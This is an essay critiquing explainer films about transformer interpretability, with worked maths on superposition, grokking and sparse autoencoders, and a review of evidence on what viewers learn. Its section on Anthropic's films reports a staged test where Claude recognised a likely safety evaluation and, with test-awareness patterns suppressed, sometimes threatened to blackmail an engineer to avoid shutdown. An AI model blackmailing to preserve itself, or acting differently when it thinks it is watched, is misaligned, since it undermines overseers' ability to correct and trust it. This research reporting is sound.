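Some neurons that appear to store facts may do something else. In *Darkness Visible*, Balogh (2026) used an established method to identify "knowledge neurons" in the last MLP block of GPT-2 Small. The method selected many of the same neurons for nearly every fact, and switching off the top 20 for each prompt raised the probability of the right answer by 8 percentage points on average. Balogh concludes that these neurons strengthen or weaken answers that attention has already supplied. But this result comes from one block of a small model, and most fact retrieval may happen before the last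 block.

The argument over single neurons extends beyond facts. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) report that neurons can describe a model's computation as compactly as the features that sparse autoencoders find. Their example is a circuit of about 100 neurons that makes verbs agree with their subjects. Individual neurons can therefore be useful units of analysis, but a circuit of 100 neurons is very different from a single neuron storing each fact.

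### An example that doesn't have to be true

| Part of the film's example | Evidence from trained models |
|---|---|
| Attention brings the first name to the surname | Pythia does this in its first two layers |
| The fact becomes a direction in the vector | A simple classifier can read the sport from Pythia's vector |
| One MLP block looks up the fact | Pythia spreads the lookup over several blocks |
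| One neuron recognises one person | Qwen2.5-7B has such neurons for many popular names, but the evidence in other models is weaker |
| That neuron adds all the person's facts | In Pythia, different neurons mattered for different facts about Michael Jordan |

The arithmetic is correct even if trained models work differently. An example with two names and one sport shows viewers what a row, a bias, ReLU and a column each contribute, and is much easier to follow than 50,000 neurons with no obvious meaning. Theorists use similar constructions. *Fine-Tuning Dynamics of In-Context Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) assigns three neurons to every possible pair of a subject and an attribute, and proves that such a block would answer every question correctly. The proof shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training would find them.

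In the philosophy paper *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features*, Beckmann (2026) goes further in defending the simplification. Beckmann recommends Sanderson's film as an introduction and presents a version of the Michael Jordan example as an "idealized case". Superposition does not undermine the mechanism, Beckmann argues, because a matrix can connect one direction with another just as it connects one neuron with another. If "Michael Jordan" is a pattern across many neurons, the second matrix can still map that pattern to "basketball".

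This works for the second matrix but not for the AND gate, which is where the Pythia team got stuck. ReLU acts on each neuron separately, so a model that spreads "Michael Jordan" over many neurons also has to spread the AND over them, and the film's calculation no longer describes any single neuron.

Sanderson and Sun never claim that a real model contains their neuron, so the example is fair. However, they state their assumptions about directions before the calculation and don't raise the doubt about single neurons until after the parameter count, which is harder to defend. One more sentence at the start would have told viewers that the neuron is invented too.

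## Directions of meaning, and the demonstration that contained an error

The Michael Jordan example assumes that a direction in the model's vector space can represent an idea. 3Blue1Brown introduces that assumption two films earlier, in Chapter 5, with the famous example of subtracting the embedding of "man" from that of "king", adding that of "woman", and looking for the nearest word. The film draws the arrow from "man" to "woman" almost parallel to the arrow from "king" to "queen", so the result should be close to "queen". Their shared direction would then represent gender, and a model could add a vector in that direction to any suitable vector.

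Sanderson admits in the film that this works only roughly. In the model he tried, "queen" was somewhat further from the predicted point than the picture suggests. He thinks this is because people don't use "queen" only as the feminine of "king". He got better results with words for family members.

### "Man is to king as woman is to king"

Programs usually answer such a question by giving every word d in the vocabulary a score:

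score(d) = cos(d, king) − cos(d, man) + cos(d, woman)

Here cos is the cosine similarity of two vectors. "King" has a big advantage because its cosine with itself is 1. Suppose "king" has a cosine of 0.23 with "man" and 0.13 with "woman". Its score is 1 − 0.23 + 0.13 = 0.90. If "queen" has cosines of 0.65 with "king", 0.17 with "man" and 0.32 with "woman", it scores 0.80, so the best answer to the sum is "king".

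Most programs that complete word analogies exclude the three input words from their answers. *Fair is Better than Sensational* (Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot, 2019) removed this restriction and repeated a standard test with a well-known set of embeddings trained on Google News. The test covers grammar (car, cars, table, tables) and facts (Paris, France, Tokyo, Japan). Accuracy fell from 74 to 21 per cent. Usually the program repeated an input word, as in "man is to king as woman is to king".

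The unrestricted test, which allows "king" as an answer, is demanding. If the arrows from "man" to "woman" and from "king" to "queen" are equally long, the sum is nearer to "queen" than to "king" only when the angle between the arrows is less than 60 degrees. If "king" is excluded, "queen" can still be the answer when the arrows point in quite different directions, provided no other word is closer.

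Researchers had also cited "he is to doctor as she is to nurse" as evidence of sexism in embeddings, but the restriction prevented the program from returning "doctor". When Nissim and colleagues removed the restriction, the program returned "doctor". They stress that embeddings do contain human biases, but that analogies are a poor way to measure them.

These embeddings are older than transformers, but the sum is no more precise in a language model. Guha (2026), in *Representational Capacity*, tried it on a language model's embedding table, leaving out every token that contained "king", "woman" or "women". "Queen" was among the 40 nearest tokens but not first, and "girl" was also on the list. Guha takes this as support for directions of meaning, but the support is weak because "queen" might be close to "king" without any subtraction.

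### More features than dimensions

A space with n dimensions has room for only n perpendicular directions. If every feature needed its own perpendicular direction, GPT-3 could represent at most 12,288 features at each position. Superposition allows more features by letting their directions overlap slightly, but it works only if few of the overlapping features are active at once.

An extreme case shows why. Three features lie in a plane with their directions 120 degrees apart, so each pair has a cosine of −0.5. The model reads a feature by taking the dot product of the current vector with that feature's direction and applying ReLU.

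| Active features | Reading for an active feature | Reading for an inactive feature |
|---|---|---|
| One | 1 | 0 |
| Two | 0.5 | 0 |
| All three | 0 | (none inactive) |

With one active feature, the readings are correct. With two, both are half as strong as they should be, and with three, the vectors cancel out and every reading is zero.

Features interfere less in larger spaces. Two random directions in n dimensions typically have a cosine of about 1/√n, which is 0.009 in GPT-3, where n is 12,288. The overlaps are as often negative as positive, so they partly cancel, and k active features disturb the reading of another by about √(k/n). This is 0.09 for 100 active features, small enough for a neuron's bias to remove, but it reaches 1, as large as the signal itself, when 12,288 are active. A model can therefore have directions for millions of features, as long as any one piece of text involves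 only a small fraction of them.

### Ten thousand vectors in a hundred dimensions

In Chapter 7, Sanderson tries to show how much room this creates. He starts with 10,000 random vectors of 100 numbers each and plots the angle between each pair. A short Python program then nudges the vectors closer to perpendicular, and in the final plot every angle seems to lie between 89 and 91 degrees.

That result is impossible, and the proof needs only school algebra. Call the vectors v₁ to v_N, each of length 1, and let S_ab be the sum, over all the vectors, of coordinate a times coordinate b. Multiplying out the squares gives

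sum over all i and j of (vᵢ·vⱼ)² = sum over all a and b of (S_ab)²

No term on the right is negative, so the right-hand side is at least as large as the sum of the n terms in which a and b are the same coordinate. The numbers S₁₁ to S_nn add up to N because every vector has length 1, and the squares of n numbers that add up to N must add up to at least N²/n. The dot product of two unit vectors is the cosine of the angle between them, so the squared cosines add up to at least N²/n.

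With 10,000 vectors in 100 dimensions, this minimum is 1,000,000. Each vector's cosine with itself is 1, which accounts for 10,000 of the total. The other 990,000 has to come from pairs of different vectors, so the average squared cosine of such a pair is at least

(N/n − 1) / (N − 1) = 99/9,999 ≈ 0.0099

The typical (root-mean-square) cosine is therefore at least 0.0995, which corresponds to an angle of 84.3 degrees. The cosine of 89 degrees is only 0.0175, and its square is less than a thirtieth of the required average.

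If most pairs are inside the range, others must be far outside it to make up the total. A pair can contribute at most 1, when its vectors point in the same or opposite directions, so at least 0.96 per cent of the 50 million pairs, or about 480,000, must be outside the range. Sanderson and Sun now explain on the lesson page that "a few pairs" had gone to dot products near ±1, in the wings of the plot.

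The simplest arrangement of this kind has 100 copies of each of 100 perpendicular directions. Every pair is either exactly perpendicular or identical, and 0.99 per cent of pairs are identical. A plot of the angles would have a huge spike at 90 degrees and a small, easily overlooked one at zero.

### Why the program made copies

Sanderson blames a bad cost function, which calculates the number that the program tries to reduce. *Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma*, a page of notes on the film, includes code with the same numbers of vectors and dimensions, probably copied from the screen. In that code, the cost for each pair of vectors is the amount by which the size of their cosine exceeds 0.01, or zero if it doesn't. The cost is therefore 0.99 for two identical vectors and 0.10 for a pair with a cosine of 0.11.

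This penalty is far too small for identical vectors. The table compares three arrangements under this penalty and two alternatives, one that sums the squares of the cosines and one that sums their 40th powers. Each figure is the penalty per vector.

| Arrangement | Code in the notes | Squares | 40th powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 copies of 100 perpendicular directions | 98 | 99 | 99 |
| Random directions | about 700 | 100 | almost 0 |
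| Every cosine at 0.0995 or −0.0995 | about 895 | 99 | almost 0 |

The last arrangement would be ideal, though no set of 10,000 vectors in 100 dimensions quite achieves it. The code gives it the highest penalty and gives the copies by far the lowest, so the program probably worked as written. Squaring the cosines, an obvious fix, would hardly help, because all three arrangements would then get about the same penalty. Raising the cosines to a high power does distinguish them, and Guha uses powers between 40 and 60 when spreading vectors out by the same general method.

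From sets of 2,000 to 32,000 vectors, Guha derived a formula for the largest cosine that remains after this kind of optimisation:

largest cosine ≈ √(1.293 × ln(N/n) / n)

For the film's numbers this gives 0.244, so a correct program would probably have ended with angles between about 76 and 104 degrees. The inequality above allows at most 103 vectors in 100 dimensions if every pair must be between 89 and 91 degrees apart.

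### What is still true

Sanderson is still right about the general point that the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Placing vectors one at a time shows why. In 12,288 dimensions, the chance that a random direction makes an angle outside 85 to 95 degrees with a given vector is about 4 in 10²². Each vector already in place rules out only that fraction of all directions, so there is room for another until the vectors together rule out every direction.

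| Dimensions | Share of directions each vector rules out | Vectors certain to fit |
|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 2 in 10⁸ | about 40 million |
| 8,192 | 3 in 10¹⁵ | about 4 × 10¹⁴ |
| 12,288 | 4 in 10²² | about 3 × 10²¹ |

Each extra 4,096 dimensions multiplies the number by seven to nine million.

The lesson page now includes estimates from a viewer, Nick Yoder, that GPT-3's 12,288 dimensions can hold well over 40 billion vectors, and probably more than 10¹⁷, with every pair between 85 and 95 degrees apart. Both figures are safe. Forty billion vectors form 8 × 10²⁰ pairs, and even if all the vectors were drawn at random, only about 0.3 pairs would be expected to fall outside that range. Yoder seems too pessimistic about the narrower range of 89 to 91 degrees, where he says nothing interesting happens below 250,000 dimensions. By the argument used in the table, nearly 30 million vectors fit into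 100,000 dimensions.

The film's example failed because this exponential growth starts very slowly. If ε is the largest cosine allowed, the number of vectors certain to fit in n dimensions grows roughly like e^(nε²/2). At 89 degrees in 100 dimensions, the exponent is 0.015, so the exponential factor is 1.02. At 85 degrees in 100 dimensions, the factor is about 1.5, and no more than 412 vectors can fit. At 85 degrees in 12,288 dimensions, the exponent is nearly 47.

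Researchers often leave out this dependence on the angle. Simon Says' *Almost Orthogonal Vectors* (2025) quotes a machine-learning paper's claim that an n-dimensional representation can hold a number of almost perpendicular directions proportional to exp(n). The paper cites a passage in Anthropic's work on superposition, which is one sentence with a link to the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, a theorem about mapping points into fewer dimensions while nearly preserving their distances. Someone who took exp(n) literally would expect 100 dimensions to hold about 10⁴³ directions and would see nothing suspicious in 10,000.

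With a realistic angle, however, size makes a big difference. *How much superposition is there* estimates that 10 trillion concepts in 8,192 dimensions would interfere with one another far less than 100,000 concepts in GPT-2's 768. This fits the formula because interference depends on the logarithm of the number of concepts, which grows much more slowly here than the number of dimensions.

### How the correction travelled

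Yoder appears to have found the error. In an article about his calculations, he writes that he shared his findings with Sanderson, who appreciated the "technical correction" and invited him to present the findings to the 3Blue1Brown audience. A viewer did the checking that a referee might have done for a paper, as also happened with the loss spikes in Nanda's research session.

Sanderson and Sun put a frank correction in the text of the lesson, where the demonstration appears. The correction misstates the number of vectors, saying that 100,000 can't be this nearly perpendicular in 100 dimensions, when the demonstration used 10,000. The bound rules out both. It is unclear whether the film itself carries a correction. YouTube doesn't let creators replace the footage of a published video, so someone who only watches it would depend on a note in the description or comments. The notes with the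 Python code still give the range of 89 to 91 degrees and link to that moment in the film.

Yoder's article reached many more people when lawrenceyan posted it to Hacker News as *Language Models Pack Billions of Concepts into 12k Dimensions*. Some of the 94 comments were sceptical. One commenter, cgadski, pointed out that mathematicians have long studied this problem as spherical codes, which the article never mentions, and found its main graph inconsistent. A constant that Yoder uses for very large spaces comes from either 30,000 vectors in two dimensions or two vectors in 30,000 dimensions, depending on how one reads the axis. These are serious objections to his method, but the figure of 40 billion holds up without it.

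Another commenter, yorwba, argued that Yoder tolerates too much error. Keeping unrelated vectors nearly perpendicular is easy, but a model also has to preserve which of several related vectors are closer together, and small errors can change that order. Yorwba therefore thought Yoder was much too optimistic in concluding that current models have more than enough dimensions for human knowledge and reasoning. The title that lawrenceyan used goes further, because it presents a calculation of how many directions could exist as if it showed what models contain.

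### How much of the room models use

Measurements of real embeddings look quite different from the plot shown in the film. In *A Short Survey on Almost Orthogonal Vectors*, Luisto (2025) compared all pairs of token embeddings in each of 13 models. In the smallest GPT-2, the average cosine was 0.27, which corresponds to an angle of about 74 degrees. Averages for the other models ranged from 0.02 in one version of RoBERTa to 0.53 in DistilBERT, both relatives of BERT. Pairs pointing in nearly opposite directions seemed not to occur.

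The average cosine of 0.27 could come from a component that all the embeddings share, rather than from GPT-2 being short of space. Such a component would give every pair a positive cosine, and subtracting it would bring the average close to zero. Luisto also points out that embeddings don't need to be as perpendicular as possible, since related tokens ought to be similar. Most embeddings probably mix several feature directions, so the angles between tokens don't directly show the angles between features.

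Guha took the same kind of measurement in dozens of open models and summarised each model by adding two standard deviations to its average cosine. The models fell into two groups, one with values above 0.2 and one with values below 0.1. Luisto's figures give GPT-2 a value of about 0.38. Nearly all the models in the high group, like GPT-2, use the same matrix to read tokens in and to score them at the end, but a few models break the pattern, and Guha does not settle on a cause. Within the low group, larger models tended to have smaller values.

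Llama 2 7B, one of the models in the low group, has 4,096 dimensions, 32,000 tokens and a value of 0.0645. A formula for random vectors allows only about 277 directions with cosines that small, so Guha concludes that training packs directions much more tightly than chance would. The comparison does not support this, because the formula limits the largest cosine among all pairs, while the measured value excludes the most similar few per cent. Random vectors in 4,096 dimensions would score about 0.031 on Guha's measure, so Llama's embeddings are less perpendicular than random ones.

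*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* supports this reading with a result on untrained models. It examines the vectors that a model uses to score tokens at the end of its computation. After a standard rescaling, random, untrained vectors showed the same perpendicular arrangement as trained ones. Directions in a space with many dimensions are nearly perpendicular by default, so finding near-perpendicular directions in a model is weak evidence that the model uses superposition.

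Sparse autoencoders provide better evidence. Anthropic's researchers used them to extract millions of features from Claude 3 Sonnet, probably far more than the model has dimensions. Guha estimates that Llama 2 7B has room for about 40 million directions, but this is a geometric limit, not a count of what the model has learned. The estimate is also very uncertain, since Guha's simpler formula, with the constant 1.293, gives about 2.2 billion for the same model, and both formulas are based on experiments with at most 32,000 vectors.

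Any such count also assumes that each feature needs exactly one direction. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025) looked for exceptions. According to a summary by IAIFI, an American institute for AI and physics, they found that language models arrange days of the week and months of the year in circles, and use them for calculations that wrap around, such as counting past the end of a week. A circle needs two dimensions, and a day's place on it depends on both. An arrow like the one from "man" to "woman" can't represent this, because moving along a straight line never leads from Sunday back to Monday.

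## Films that animate mechanisms found in trained networks

Stephen Welch's 34-minute film *The most complex model we actually understand*, released on his YouTube channel Welch Labs in December 2025, animates a small transformer that learned to add on a clock face. The network contains a simpler counterpart to the circle that language models use for the days of the week. Researchers measured this mechanism in a trained model, whereas 3Blue1Brown made up the adjective head and Michael Jordan neuron in its videos. Anthropic and the channel Rational Animations have also made films about research findings. Such films can still mislead, because their makers choose which findings to show and later research may change how those findings are interpreted.

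### Adding on a clock face

The network receives two numbers, a and b, and has to give the remainder when their sum is divided by 113. For 100 and 30, the sum is 130 and the answer is 17.

In 575-lab's *Grokking on modular addition*, a public rerun of the experiment, a one-layer transformer trained on 3,830 of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. By its 136th pass through these examples, it got more than 99 per cent of them right, but it did little better than chance on the other pairs for thousands of passes. Then it abruptly learned the general rule. Researchers call this delayed jump grokking. A team at OpenAI discovered it in 2021, supposedly because someone left a model training over a holiday, though Welch notes under his film that he couldn't reach the team to confirm the story.

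Nanda and his collaborators found that such a network learns to place each number on several circles, one for each frequency k that it uses. With w = 2πk/113, the number a becomes the pair cos(wa) and sin(wa), the coordinates of a clock hand turned through the angle wa. Since 113 steps make exactly k full turns, 130 and 17 put the hand in the same place, so the network never has to do a division.

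To add the numbers, the network adds the angles with two identities from school trigonometry:

cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

It then scores every possible answer c:

score(c) = cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc)

For each c, cos(wc) and sin(wc) are fixed numbers, so the network can store them in its last matrix. The score is 1 for the right answer and lower for all others.

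With one frequency, though, the margin can be tiny. The network in Welch's film uses frequency 4, among others. At that frequency, 28 steps make almost exactly one full turn, so 45 scores nearly as high as 17. The network therefore adds the scores from several frequencies. The table shows the effect if two of the other frequencies are 14 and 35.

| Answer to 100 + 30 | Frequency 4 | Frequency 14 | Frequency 35 | Total |
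|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 (correct) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 18 | 0.975 | 0.712 | −0.367 | 1.32 |
| 45 | 0.998 | −0.981 | −0.468 | −0.45 |

### What Welch shows and what he leaves out

The film follows the numbers through the network. Individual entries in the embeddings look noisy, but some weighted sums of them form clean sine and cosine waves. Welch then uses clocks to explain why waves are useful for this task. In the MLP block, he plots a neuron's activity against both inputs and finds diagonal ridges. The sum a + b is constant along each diagonal, so the neuron responds to the sum, whichever two numbers produced it. The film also covers the trigonometric identity for the cosine of a sum and how the structure develops during training.

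Nanda and his collaborators had tested this account in several ways. A neuron's values for all the possible pairs form a vector with more than 12,000 dimensions. In his 2024 talk, Nanda explained that, under this account, these vectors should lie close to a six-dimensional subspace, and they do. The six dimensions probably come from multiplying 1, cos(wa) or sin(wa) by 1, cos(wb) or sin(wb). That gives nine patterns, and treating a and b alike merges three pairs, leaving six. The network also did far worse when the researchers removed the parts of the computation that the algorithm needs, and slightly better when they removed everything else.

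In another test, the researchers tracked the mechanism as it formed by removing the important frequencies from the network's output and recalculating its loss on the training examples. They called the result the excluded loss. At first, removing the frequencies makes little difference, because the network has only memorised its examples. The excluded loss then rises while accuracy on new pairs is still poor, so the network is building the trigonometric mechanism well before that accuracy suddenly jumps. The memorised answers disappear in a final clean-up phase. Welch covers this test too, but says in his notes that the animation doesn't show the removal of frequency 4 from the final output.

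He also left out one of four terms when he broke a wave pattern into its parts, to avoid explaining negative frequencies. The missing term contains a wave of frequency 109. At whole numbers, this wave is the same as one of frequency 4, since 109 = 113 − 4, so viewers lose nothing they need.

The third omission, which matters more, is the uncertainty about how the network multiplies cos(wa) by cos(wb). The identities require this product, but attention most naturally adds its inputs. Nanda and his collaborators suggested that the neurons approximate the product with ReLU. Attention could also produce it, because a head multiplies each value by a weight that depends on the input. Welch found more evidence for attention in his own exploration, but he mentions this only in the notes under the film. This is one person's unpublished check, but it leaves an important step uncertain in a model described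 in the film's title as one "we actually understand".

Networks trained on this task do not all use the same algorithm. Quanta Magazine (2024) calls the competing methods "clocks" and "pizzas". In the pizza method, the network adds the two clock hands as vectors and computes its answer from the direction of their midpoint.

Nanda later reviewed *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking*, his first write-up, and said that people "often overrate it" and that he didn't fully understand some details of even this model. He thinks its main value was proving that this kind of reverse engineering is possible. He had earlier told Filan that it is hard to make progress on a complex system without first understanding part of it well.

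Near the end, Welch spends a little over two minutes on Anthropic's study of how Claude 3.5 Haiku determines where to break a line of text. The researchers found that the model represents the number of characters so far as a position on a curve in six dimensions. Attention rotates this curve to compare positions on it, which lets the model determine how much room is left. The geometry resembles the clock's, but the study explains only one small skill of a large model, while the little transformer does nothing except add.

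### Curves, dogs and cars

Rational Animations' 2024 film *What Do Neural Networks Really Learn?* covers an older and larger network, InceptionV1, which sorts photographs into 1,000 categories, more than 100 of them dog breeds. InceptionV1 is a convolutional network, not a transformer. Its layers slide small grids of weights, called filters, across the image, and each filter responds to one kind of local pattern. Chris Olah and his colleagues had found neurons in the network that respond to curves, dog heads and parts of cars.

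Many of the pictures in the film are themselves research results. To find out what a neuron responds to, researchers start with random pixels and repeatedly change them to make the neuron more active. This alone produces static, but recognisable shapes appear if they also shift, rotate and rescale the image slightly at each step. One supposed dog detector produced a snout with another snout inside it. Arthur Frost explains in his script that the neuron seems to respond to snouts, and the process had filled the image with as much snout as possible. The picture shows an extreme stimulus, not what the network "sees" in an ordinary photograph.

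The evidence is strongest for curve detectors. These neurons respond to photographs of curves, and as a curve rotates, one neuron becomes less active while the next becomes more active. Researchers could also read the algorithm from the weights, write their own curve detector and substitute it for the original to test whether the network still worked. In the next layer, a circle detector combines signals from curves positioned to form a circle. A car detector similarly responds to windows above wheels.

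Frost then turns to a less tidy example, a channel that responds to cat faces, fox faces and cars. Nobody knows why it includes cars. He warns that the research methods can show what a neuron does but not whether they have found everything it does. This caveat comes right after the clearest examples, when viewers are most likely to need it. The examples also come from a small part of one network. *Zoom In*, one of the film's sources, says the researchers have "only scratched the surface of understanding a single vision model".

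### A dictionary for a language model

Neurons that respond to several unrelated things are even more common in language models. Welch Labs' *The Dark Matter of AI [Mechanistic Interpretability]* (2024) is about sparse autoencoders, which researchers have used to try to separate the features that these neurons respond to.

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a model's activity using a few entries from a large dictionary. Sankaran (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders*, gives the formula. If x is the model's activity at one token, then

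x ≈ c + z₁v₁ + z₂v₂ + … + z_K v_K

Here c is a fixed vector, each v is a direction in the dictionary, and each z is the strength of that entry. Researchers train the autoencoder to reproduce x accurately while keeping nearly all the z values at zero. They usually label an entry by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly.

Welch's example is Google's Gemma, which has 26 layers. Google DeepMind had published more than 400 trained autoencoders for its Gemma models, so people outside the company could look for features too. A film can show an entry becoming active as the model reads a text, or it can show steering, in which someone fixes an entry at a high value and the model's answers change. Steering is better evidence than a label because it shows the entry affecting what the model writes.

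The film's title comes from Olah, who compared the features that researchers believe are in a model but haven't extracted to dark matter. Autoencoders with larger dictionaries should extract some of them, but part of what autoencoders miss may not consist of such features.

Film-makers also need to choose carefully which extracted features to show. Ten features from a dictionary of a million are 0.001 per cent of it, and a film-maker will naturally choose ones that viewers can recognise at once over ones that respond to a mixture of punctuation, code and fragments of place names. Showing only the examples that activate a feature most strongly can also mislead, because its weaker responses are often less consistent. A film could give a fairer impression by including some features picked at random.

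### Hopes of 2024

*What Do Neural Networks Really Learn?* is about a field whose ultimate goal, according to the film's description, is to "precisely reverse engineer the algorithms encoded in" neural networks' parameters. The description calls this goal ambitious, and Frost says only that such research "might be a key tool" for understanding AI decisions. Still, viewers in 2024 would have concluded that the field was aiming at complete explanations. Later that year, Welch Labs presented steering as a way to control a model's behaviour directly.

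The doubts grew within months. In January 2025, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) covered autoencoders at length and argued that current ways of dividing a network into parts lack solid theoretical foundations. Nanda was one of its many co-authors. That March, his team at Google DeepMind, which had published the autoencoders for Gemma, reported that simple classifiers detected harmful requests better than autoencoder features did, and gave autoencoders a lower priority.

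Researchers also disagree about steering. Stanford's *Methodological disaster zone*, a playful web page about the field's methods, mentions the paper *AxBench*, subtitled "Even simple baselines outperform sparse autoencoders", and a reply titled "Actually, Sparse Autoencoders can outperform simple baselines". So a film that shows an autoencoder steering a model is accurate about what happens, but viewers can't tell whether an ordinary instruction in the prompt would have worked better.

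By the end of 2025, Nanda's team had given up full reverse engineering as its main goal and turned to more modest work on particular safety problems, using whatever methods helped. Others remained more hopeful. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in 2025 that recent breakthroughs had convinced him that interpretability was "on the right track", though he warned that AI was advancing faster.

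The two 2024 films have therefore dated unevenly. A curve detector in InceptionV1 still works as Rational Animations showed it, and a sparse autoencoder still follows the same formula, but the films' forecasts and their impression of which method matters most have aged much faster. Welch's film about modular addition should last longer because it explains one fixed network and does not depend on the method spreading to larger ones.

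### Anthropic's films about Claude

Anthropic has released short films with several of its papers. The first of the main films, released in March 2025, shares its title with an article, *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025). Its best example is a rhyming couplet whose first line ends with "grab it". Before Claude 3.5 Haiku starts the second line, the concept "rabbit" is active as a possible ending. When the researchers suppressed that concept, the model wrote a line ending in "habit" instead, and when they inserted "green", it wrote one ending in "green". These interventions are good evidence that the model plans the ending, because changing the active concept changed the whole line.

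First-hand accounts can include details that an outside film-maker couldn't know. The researchers say they set out to show that the model does not plan ahead, and were surprised to find that it does. They also studied how it adds 36 + 59. One path in the model estimates the size of the answer while another works out the last digit, which is addition modulo 10. When asked how it got 95, though, Claude describes carrying the 1, as schoolchildren do.

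In the article, Anthropic acknowledges that the method captures only a fraction of the computation, even for short prompts, and that some of what it reveals may be an artefact of the tools. Understanding one circuit took a few hours of human work. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) report in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, the paper behind the film, that the method gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The YouTube description of Anthropic's film, *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, mentions "significant steps towards understanding" but none of these limits. A mirror of the YouTube page lists about 220,000 views, far more than Nanda's walkthroughs have had.

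*Translating Claude's thoughts into language* came out in May 2026. The film lasts less than two minutes, according to jc-aiwiki, a site of notes on AI, and introduces natural language autoencoders. One copy of Claude turns the numbers inside the model into a written description, and another copy tries to recover the numbers from that description. Training makes the recovered numbers more like the originals. In a staged test, Claude could have blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. It didn't, and the description of its internal activity included the phrase "likely a safety evaluation".

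digifella's *Anthropic’s Research* (2026) summarises the film as saying that a close match confirms the accuracy of the text. But a match only shows that the text carries enough information to rebuild the numbers. Individual sentences can still be wrong. AI Beat (2026) reports that the paper is open about this problem, and that the descriptions sometimes contradict one another. They can be useful anyway. In Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders*, the company says that they led researchers to the training data that had made an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answer English questions in other languages.

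Two months later, Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) tested the point about blackmail more directly. It describes a method that finds, for each word in the vocabulary, the internal pattern that makes Claude more likely to use that word later, and it calls the collection of these patterns the J-space. In the blackmail test, the patterns for "fake" and "fictional" were active in Claude Sonnet 4.5 before it wrote anything. When the researchers switched off the patterns related to being tested, the model sometimes threatened blackmail. Its suspicion therefore seems to have affected its behaviour, which a written description of its thoughts could not have established.

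In the accompanying film's gentler example, Anthropic asked Claude to think about the Golden Gate Bridge while copying an unrelated sentence, and the patterns for "bridge" and "California" became active. Axios' *Anthropic says Claude has carved out its own space to ponder* (2026) quotes the film's claim that "We can find what Claude is thinking, but not telling us". In the article, Anthropic calls the method "an imperfect tool" and says that most of Claude's processing takes place outside the J-space. Each pattern corresponds to a single word, so the method may miss a thought that no single word expresses.

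These films advertise Anthropic as well as explain its research. The 2025 article ends by inviting readers to apply for jobs, and the films make the company look unusually able to understand its own product. Welch also spends 40 seconds of his modular-addition film promoting a book. Outsiders can't fully repeat the experiments because Anthropic doesn't publish Claude's weights. But it has released code and interactive demonstrations for open models alongside both 2026 methods, and it invited outside experts to comment on the J-space paper.

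Some viewers are tired of the claims. *J-Space* (2026), an article published a week after the announcement, responds "Again?" to the news that Anthropic can monitor Claude's thoughts. The company can also be more candid on camera. In a longer filmed discussion between four of its staff, which digifella's *Anthropic Discussion about how LLM think* (2026) summarises, Stuart Ritchie of the research communications team asks whether a language model is a glorified auto-complete or is really thinking, and says "Nobody really knows".

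## What viewers learn, and what they only feel they have learned

3Blue1Brown's overview of transformers has 11 million views, but only one controlled experiment seems to have tested what people learn from the channel's transformer films. Of its 90 participants, 30 watched the films. Nobody appears to have surveyed the films' ordinary viewers, or tested the audiences for Nanda's recordings or Anthropic's films. The other evidence comes from studies of what students believe about language models and experiments on confidence and learning in other subjects, including physics and darts.

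### Thirty people and a quiz

*Transformer Explainer* (Cho, Kim and colleagues, 2024) presents a web page that runs GPT-2 live in the browser. Users type their own text, follow it through the network on a flow diagram and change the settings that control how the program picks the next token. The paper's April 2026 version includes an experiment that compares the tool with a popular blog post and 3Blue1Brown's series.

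The researchers recruited people online who wanted to know how text-generating AI works but said they didn't understand it. They randomly assigned each person to the tool, the blog post or the films. They had cut irrelevant passages so that the material took about 30 minutes, and participants could spend up to 45. Participants then answered seven multiple-choice questions from memory and rated their own understanding.

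The tool's users got 154 of 210 answers right (73.3 per cent). The film viewers did significantly worse, and no better than the blog post's readers. But the viewers rated their understanding about as highly as the tool's users did. One viewer, who had rated their understanding 4 out of 5, wrote, "When I got to the quiz, I didn't really remember the details". Cho and colleagues suggest that this may be "illusory understanding", in which a coherent story makes people feel they have understood something without helping them recall it.

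Another of their results fits this explanation less well. The film group was significantly less confident than the tool group about being able to explain the basics of a transformer, so the viewers seem to have had some idea of what they were missing. Groups of 30 are also too small to establish that two sets of self-ratings are equal.

Cho and colleagues don't report giving anyone the quiz beforehand, so the scores show only that the tool's users did better afterwards, not how much the films taught. They also built the tool, and two of the three instructors who helped choose the learning objectives and review the questions were co-authors. Still, this is the closest thing to a test of ordinary viewers. The participants were curious beginners, but they were paid $12 and had to take a quiz, whereas someone at home can stop after five minutes or come back the next day.

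The seven questions covered the standard design, such as what queries, keys and values do and why an MLP block follows attention. Someone could answer them all correctly and still believe that researchers had found the adjective head or the Michael Jordan neuron in GPT-3. So the experiment shows that viewers forget parts of the architecture, but not whether they mistake invented examples for discoveries.

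### What students believe about language models

Many people already have cruder misconceptions than any these films could give them. *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* (2026) reports a survey of 63 students, 52 of whom tried to explain why language models "hallucinate", or state falsehoods as if they were true. Some thought the model consults an internal database. One wrote that models "check their dataset for the closest piece of data". Another thought hallucinations occur "when tokens get very large".

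Teaching can reduce such errors quickly. *Turning Language Model Training from Black Box into a Sandbox* (2026) compares 162 students' explanations of strange model output before and after a lesson on how training works. Mentions of misconceptions, such as the idea that the model searches the web, fell from 37 to 10. More students blamed problems on the training data after the lesson, though the researchers say it did not give them a complete or expert picture. The students worked with training hands-on, so the result doesn't show that a video would do as well.

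Experts are also concerned about misconceptions among people who write rules for AI. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) discusses mistaken ideas about next-token prediction, regression to the mean, the regurgitation of training data, memory, alignment and understanding, and applies the analysis to publishers' AI policies. All six topics concern what a model does as a whole, not specifically its attention heads or neurons.

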